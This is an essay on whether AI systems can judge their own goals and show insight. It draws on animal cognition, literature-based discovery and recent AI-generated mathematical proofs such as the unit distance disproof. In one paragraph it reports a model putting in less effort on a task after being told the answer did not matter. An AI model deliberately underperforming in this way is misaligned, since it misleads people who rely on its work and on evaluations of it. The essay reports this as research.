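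Hume's followers can accept that people judge their ends but dispute how they do it. In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary on Mudd's essay, Downes (2026) objects that Mudd should have discussed the moral sense, which Hume counted among the passions. A man who wants revenge may feel ashamed of wanting it, and the shame may prove stronger. A smoker judges her desire for a cigarette by her desire to see her grandchildren grow up. In both cases, one passion judges another. Reason helps by supplying facts, such as that the intended victim of the revenge did nothing wrong, but it needs no ends of its own.

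Kant's followers will ask why the shame should have more authority than the anger. If it wins only because it is stronger, the man hasn't judged anything, any more than a scale judges the weights on it. He seems to think the shame is *right*, and that he would have reason to give up his revenge even if he felt no shame. Humeans answer that this conviction is itself something he feels, and that all justification stops somewhere. No reason to care about anything will move someone who doesn't already care about something. It seems to me that neither side has refuted the other in nearly three centuries.

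The dispute matters for machines because each side would test them differently. On Hume's account, a machine judges its ends if some of its aims can overrule others. A language model that follows instructions but refuses to help with a poisoning already does a simple version of this. Its refusal comes from training, but much of a person's moral sense also comes from upbringing. On Kant's account, the machine would have to give up an end because it recognised a good reason against it, not just because one trained tendency was stronger than another.

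An experiment could separate these possibilities, at least in behaviour. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, it built worse towers. It may have seen a reason to make less effort, or it may have responded to a discouraging tone. Researchers could give an agent either a good argument against its goal or a bad one of the same length and tone, on subjects where its training had not already settled the answer. If the agent gave up its goal equally often in both cases, it would merely be easy to discourage. If it gave up its goal only for good arguments, including arguments against standards it had learned in training, it would be doing what Kant's followers require of reason, as far as anyone could tell from outside. Humeans would say that such an agent must have cared about something all along, as they say of humans.

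## Whether a machine can have insight

A system can reach a goal by trying one thing after another until something works. People sometimes stop trying, see the problem differently and know at once what to do. Whether machines can do this depends partly on what happens when people do it. Psychologists began to study that with chimpanzees.

### Chimpanzees, pigeons and dominoes

During the First World War, Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife. He put a banana outside the bars and gave a chimpanzee called Sultan two hollow canes, each too short to reach it. Sultan tried for more than an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the canes, he happened to hold them in a line. He pushed the thinner one into the end of the thicker one, ran to the bars and pulled in the banana. Edward Thorndike had earlier found that cats shut in a box got faster at escaping only gradually as they practiced,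 which suggested trial and error, but Köhler thought Sultan had grasped how the canes and the banana were related.

Köhler and the other Gestalt psychologists explained insight as restructuring, in which the solver starts to represent the parts of a problem differently. For example, the solver starts to see two short sticks as one long one. In the puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes, the solver stops thinking about how to arrange the dominoes and starts thinking about the colours of the squares.

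Later experiments made the chimpanzees' success look less mysterious. In 1945, Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees a similar problem, and only two solved it within half an hour. After three days of playing with sticks, all six solved it within 20 seconds. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons two separate skills, pushing a box towards a spot and climbing on a box to peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box was elsewhere, the pigeons hesitated, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Anyone who hadn't seen the training might have credited them with insight. So insight depends on earlier learning, but it could still be a special way of combining what one has learned.

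In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every 15 seconds during problem solving how close they felt to a solution. With algebra problems the ratings rose steadily, but with insight problems they stayed low until just before the answer. This shows that people can't feel an insight coming, though the process behind it may be gradual, as it was in the network that learned modular addition.

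Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon argued in 1990 that insight is a kind of search among ways of describing a problem. In their work on the domino puzzle, one graduate student spent 18 hours on it without success. People whose boards had "bread" and "butter" written on alternate squares solved it faster than people with blank boards, because the words drew attention to how the squares pair up. On this account, a machine can't solve the puzzle by searching only among arrangements of dominoes, but it might find the proof if it can also try new descriptions of the board.

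### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by reading published papers. People with the syndrome get cold, painful fingers because the blood supply to them shuts down. Some papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, their platelets clumped easily and their blood vessels tended to constrict. Other papers reported that fish oil reduced all three. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and Swanson found no one who had connected them. He suggested that fish oil might help. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others.

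The reasoning is simple enough to turn into a procedure:

1. Collect the papers on a disease and list the bodily conditions they often mention.
2. For each condition, find substances that other papers say will change it.
3. Remove any substance that someone has already connected with the disease.
4. Rank the rest by how many of the conditions they affect.

Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that did much of this work without needing to understand blood. But if 50 conditions each led to 100 substances, someone would have up to 5,000 suggestions to consider, and Swanson relied a good deal on his own judgement of which links made medical sense.

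A machine can therefore make a discovery across two domains without having an insight. The fish oil discovery did not require anyone to see blood or fish oil in a new way, only to notice that both literatures already used the same terms.

### Problems without known answers

Before crediting a model with an insight, one has to be sure that it didn't find the answer somewhere. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

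A later test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), rules this out. Five AI systems were given 68 problems that Bloom had chosen as especially difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access apart from a stored collection of older papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and reportedly five across all attempts, including some outside these limits.

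Two out of 68 is a low score, but Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The running list on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had tested was trained on text from after June, so none could have recalled these solutions. A new solution may still be routine, and the way to find out is to examine how the proof works.

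### Points one unit apart

Mathematicians have examined one AI proof especially closely. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof, shortened it and added their individual opinions of it.

The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, giving about 2*n* pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. A knight's move in chess covers a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5, and a knight has eight moves. If the grid shrinks until √5 becomes 1, each point has eight neighbours at distance 1. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so using √65 gives 16 neighbours.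 Using √1105 gives 32.

These numbers are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be big enough to hold the longer steps, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that if the number of pairs is *n*^(1 + *x*), the largest possible *x* shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. The model's proof shows that for some arbitrarily large sets of points, *x* stays above a fixed positive number.

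We can treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Then 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and choosing different factors of this kind produces the different steps of the same length. These numbers belong to a system called a number field. Its degree measures its size, and this field has degree 2. In a suitable field of high degree, a single prime such as 101 breaks into as many factors as the degree.

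The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and use more and more primes. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this gives the same result as the original grid, whatever the field. Anyone who tried it would have had no reason to think that changing the field could help. The model instead fixed the primes and let the degree of the field grow.

The number of unit steps then multiplies as the degree increases, without requiring larger primes, but numbers in fields of higher degree are usually spread more thinly, which reduces the number of pairs. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are infinite sequences of fields in which this loss stays limited.

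Some invented figures show why this is enough. Suppose that a field of degree 2*f* gives a million^*f* points, each with an average of 2^*f* neighbours at distance 1. A million to the power 0.05 is about 2, so each point has an average of about *n*^0.05 neighbours, and there are about ½ × *n*^1.05 pairs. The exponent is the same for every *f*, whereas in Erdős's grid it falls towards 1 as the number of points grows. The actual exponent in the shortened proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it also stays fixed as points are added. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, also used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture.

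### A new idea or known ones

Most of the ideas were familiar. Other mathematicians had used the same kind of infinite sequence of fields to build codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues trace another step to a method that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. They say the novel step was letting the degree grow without limit in this problem.

Mathematicians disagree about how impressive the model's proof is. Bloom was a little less surprised once he knew that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. He thinks people missed it because finding it required a good mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, take other number fields seriously, and know the right theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the mathematicians who studied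 the proof would have found the counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

Arul Shankar, by contrast, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found the idea frightening and felt that it often doesn't work out. He warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious after seeing it.

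The model's use of known ingredients doesn't count against insight, since Sultan didn't invent the canes he used either. Its key step looks a lot like restructuring, because it swapped what everyone had kept fixed with what everyone had varied. In its written reasoning about how complicated the best arrangements of points might be, the model wrote that their enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Even if such notes are an unreliable record, this one describes the change of view that made the proof possible. This is good evidence of insight in the sense of finding a new way to see a problem, but weaker evidence that the model did this by anything other than search.

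### Seven hundred manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some serious errors among those no program has checked.

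The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it must have failed on most of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. But a typical result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. That is far less than trying every possible proof would take, so if the model was searching, its search was fairly well directed.

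The model may have come up with some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that a few were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked about this. Asking the right question can be most of the work. After Astra solved ten problems in August, people found that two other models, which nobody had asked before, could prove one of the results in an ordinary chat, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

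### Proofs that nobody has understood

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid. A program can't check that the statement at the top of the file is the real Riemann Hypothesis. The following week, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming this. Mathematicians are also still studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

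Alpöge chose the general approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he doesn't yet fully understand those steps and that his summary of them might make no sense.

If the proof holds, it will be the most impressive result a machine has helped to prove, but for now it is poor evidence about insight. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect the solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude may have found something new of this kind, or it may have applied known methods in an enormous calculation, and nobody can tell which until someone understands the proof.

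A few months earlier, Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Tao had described this situation in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They argue that proving a theorem and understanding it used to go together, because a person could hardly write a long proof without some idea of why it worked. A good proof also shows which steps are crucial, which are routine, and how the argument might extend to other cases. Experienced readers use these signs, which Klowden and Tao call the proof's smell, to judge a proof before they have checked it.

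A model trained only to produce correct proofs need not offer the reader any insight. Klowden and Tao expect it to produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but teach the reader very little. They also warn that a checker can certify the wrong statement. For example, according to Fermat's last theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If a careless translation into formal language counts 0 as a natural number, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a machine can formally disprove the mistranslated theorem.

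Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a milder case involving OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

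Klowden and Tao wrote that an AI working alone could not yet resolve deep conjectures, but the unit distance result soon made that claim out of date. People could also extract and use an explanation from that result, so a machine's proof need not be odorless. Their argument fits many of the October manuscripts better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports one mathematician's view that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away. However, a badly written proof may contain a good idea, as many human proofs have. If the text lacks an explanation, the model passed no insight on to its readers, but it may still have had some.

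### Smell and search

Tao has also used the metaphor of smell for something AI lacks. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, from the time of early reasoning models, he says that a flawed AI proof often looks perfect, and that its errors are hard to find but stupid once found. A person with this sense notices that an approach is going wrong before finding the mistake. Tao thought AI struggled most with recognizing when its approach had gone wrong.

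Tao's own example suggests how a machine might acquire this sense. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves deserve attention, and a search then examines those moves. AlphaZero won matches against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Tao says AlphaZero has in some sense developed a smell for good positions, though it can't explain its judgements.

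Those who think insight is fast search with good priors would say a machine needs nothing more to have it. A prior is how promising an idea seems before the solver tries it. A solver that gives the right idea a probability of one in a million will need about a million tries on average. If experience raises that probability to one in 20, it will need only about 20, and its quick success will look like a flash of insight to an onlooker.

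W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, has a way to make this more exact. He and his colleagues measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly:

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints are worth about a thousand tries, and 30 bits about a billion. Surprising hints also count for more. "Look for a counterexample" would normally be worth one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But someone who thought there was only a 5% chance that Erdős was wrong would learn about 4.3 bits from it (−log₂ 0.05).

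Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needed a fairly short series of hints. Sawin told him that one helpful hint would have been to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that some celebrated human proofs in the same area would need far more hints. He was relieved to hear that the model had found a counterexample rather than proved the conjecture, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim this happened, and he expects AI to solve problems soon that are harder to explain away.

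The model's reasoning looks like a search guided by some sense of which ideas are promising. Shankar reports that it ran quickly through a vast array of ideas, but slowed down and worked methodically once it reached the right one. An older model seems to have had less of this sense. Two young men who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems told Quanta Magazine that it made little progress if it recognized a problem as unsolved, so they learned to make the problem seem easier. A mathematician may also give up too soon on a famous problem, but one with a good sense of which ideas are promising should be influenced more by the idea itself than by the problem's reputation.

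The search view seems right that insight needn't be a separate mechanism. A search that includes new descriptions of the problem among its moves can do what the Gestalt psychologists called restructuring. But saying that one search beat another because it had "good priors", and so looked in better places, leaves most of insight unexplained. It doesn't explain how the search learned where to look, or whether that skill will work on a problem unlike any it has seen.

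### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can reject bad proofs. Most research has no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two trials in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from papers not yet published, so they could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results both times. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way.

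Two cases is a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. Still, the result fits Tao's complaint quite well. The agents could carry out a plan but were apparently worse at judging whether their findings amounted to a worthwhile answer.

It can also be hard to tell whose insight a discovery was. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings already contained the main idea, Claude's role was closer to an assistant's, but if they were only observations that the group had failed to explain, the explanation could still be Claude's. A full record of what Claude received and wrote would do much to settle this.

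A similar dispute followed the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Neither result's quality shows where its central idea came from.

### Models that can't know the answer

Training a model only on texts from before a discovery would remove most of this doubt. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be hard to run. There is far less text from before 1911 than developers now use, so a model trained on it might fail simply because it reasons badly. Later knowledge can also leak in through a modern preface or a wrongly dated book. A team led from Zurich has built small models with cut-offs such as 1913, but mainly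 to study how people thought at the time.

Simpler trials have worked. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on summaries of materials science papers. The program learned to represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The researchers ranked materials by how close they were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They repeated this using only papers published before various past dates. On average, the program's top 50 suggestions were eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. One of the best thermoelectrics would have ranked in the top five four years before anyone reported it as a thermoelectric.

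The program could predict later research from earlier texts, but much like Swanson, it did this by finding a connection already implicit in what people had written. It also predicted which materials researchers would choose to study, and they may sometimes have chosen poorly.

A more demanding trial used the unit distance problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents work on a problem in rounds, with partial results, objections and failed attempts carried into the next round. Its developers ran it without internet access on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that Google had released before OpenAI's disproof. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. This is the clearest case so far of a machine reaching a later discovery from earlier knowledge. It also supports the search view, since an older model found the idea by using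 many agents and a record of what had failed. But the developers already knew that the conjecture was false. If anything in their instructions suggested looking for a counterexample, the system received a hint that Gowers thinks was very valuable.

A better experiment would control the hints. Researchers could take problems solved after a model's training ended, write a series of hints for each, and give them one at a time to models and to mathematicians who hadn't seen the solution. The number of hints each solver needed would show how much of the insight came from the solver. Researchers would also have to limit the models' computing, because a machine can replace a ten-bit hint with about a thousand tries.

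They could then ask where the new idea stops working. Sawin explains why letting the degree grow doesn't easily help with a related question, how few *different* distances *n* points can have. Moving to larger fields loses about as much as it does for unit distances, but the gain from each prime is much smaller. For a prime factor of size 101, the gain is a factor of only 1 + 1/101, or about 1.01. A solver that understood why the method worked for unit distances should be able to predict this before trying the method here.
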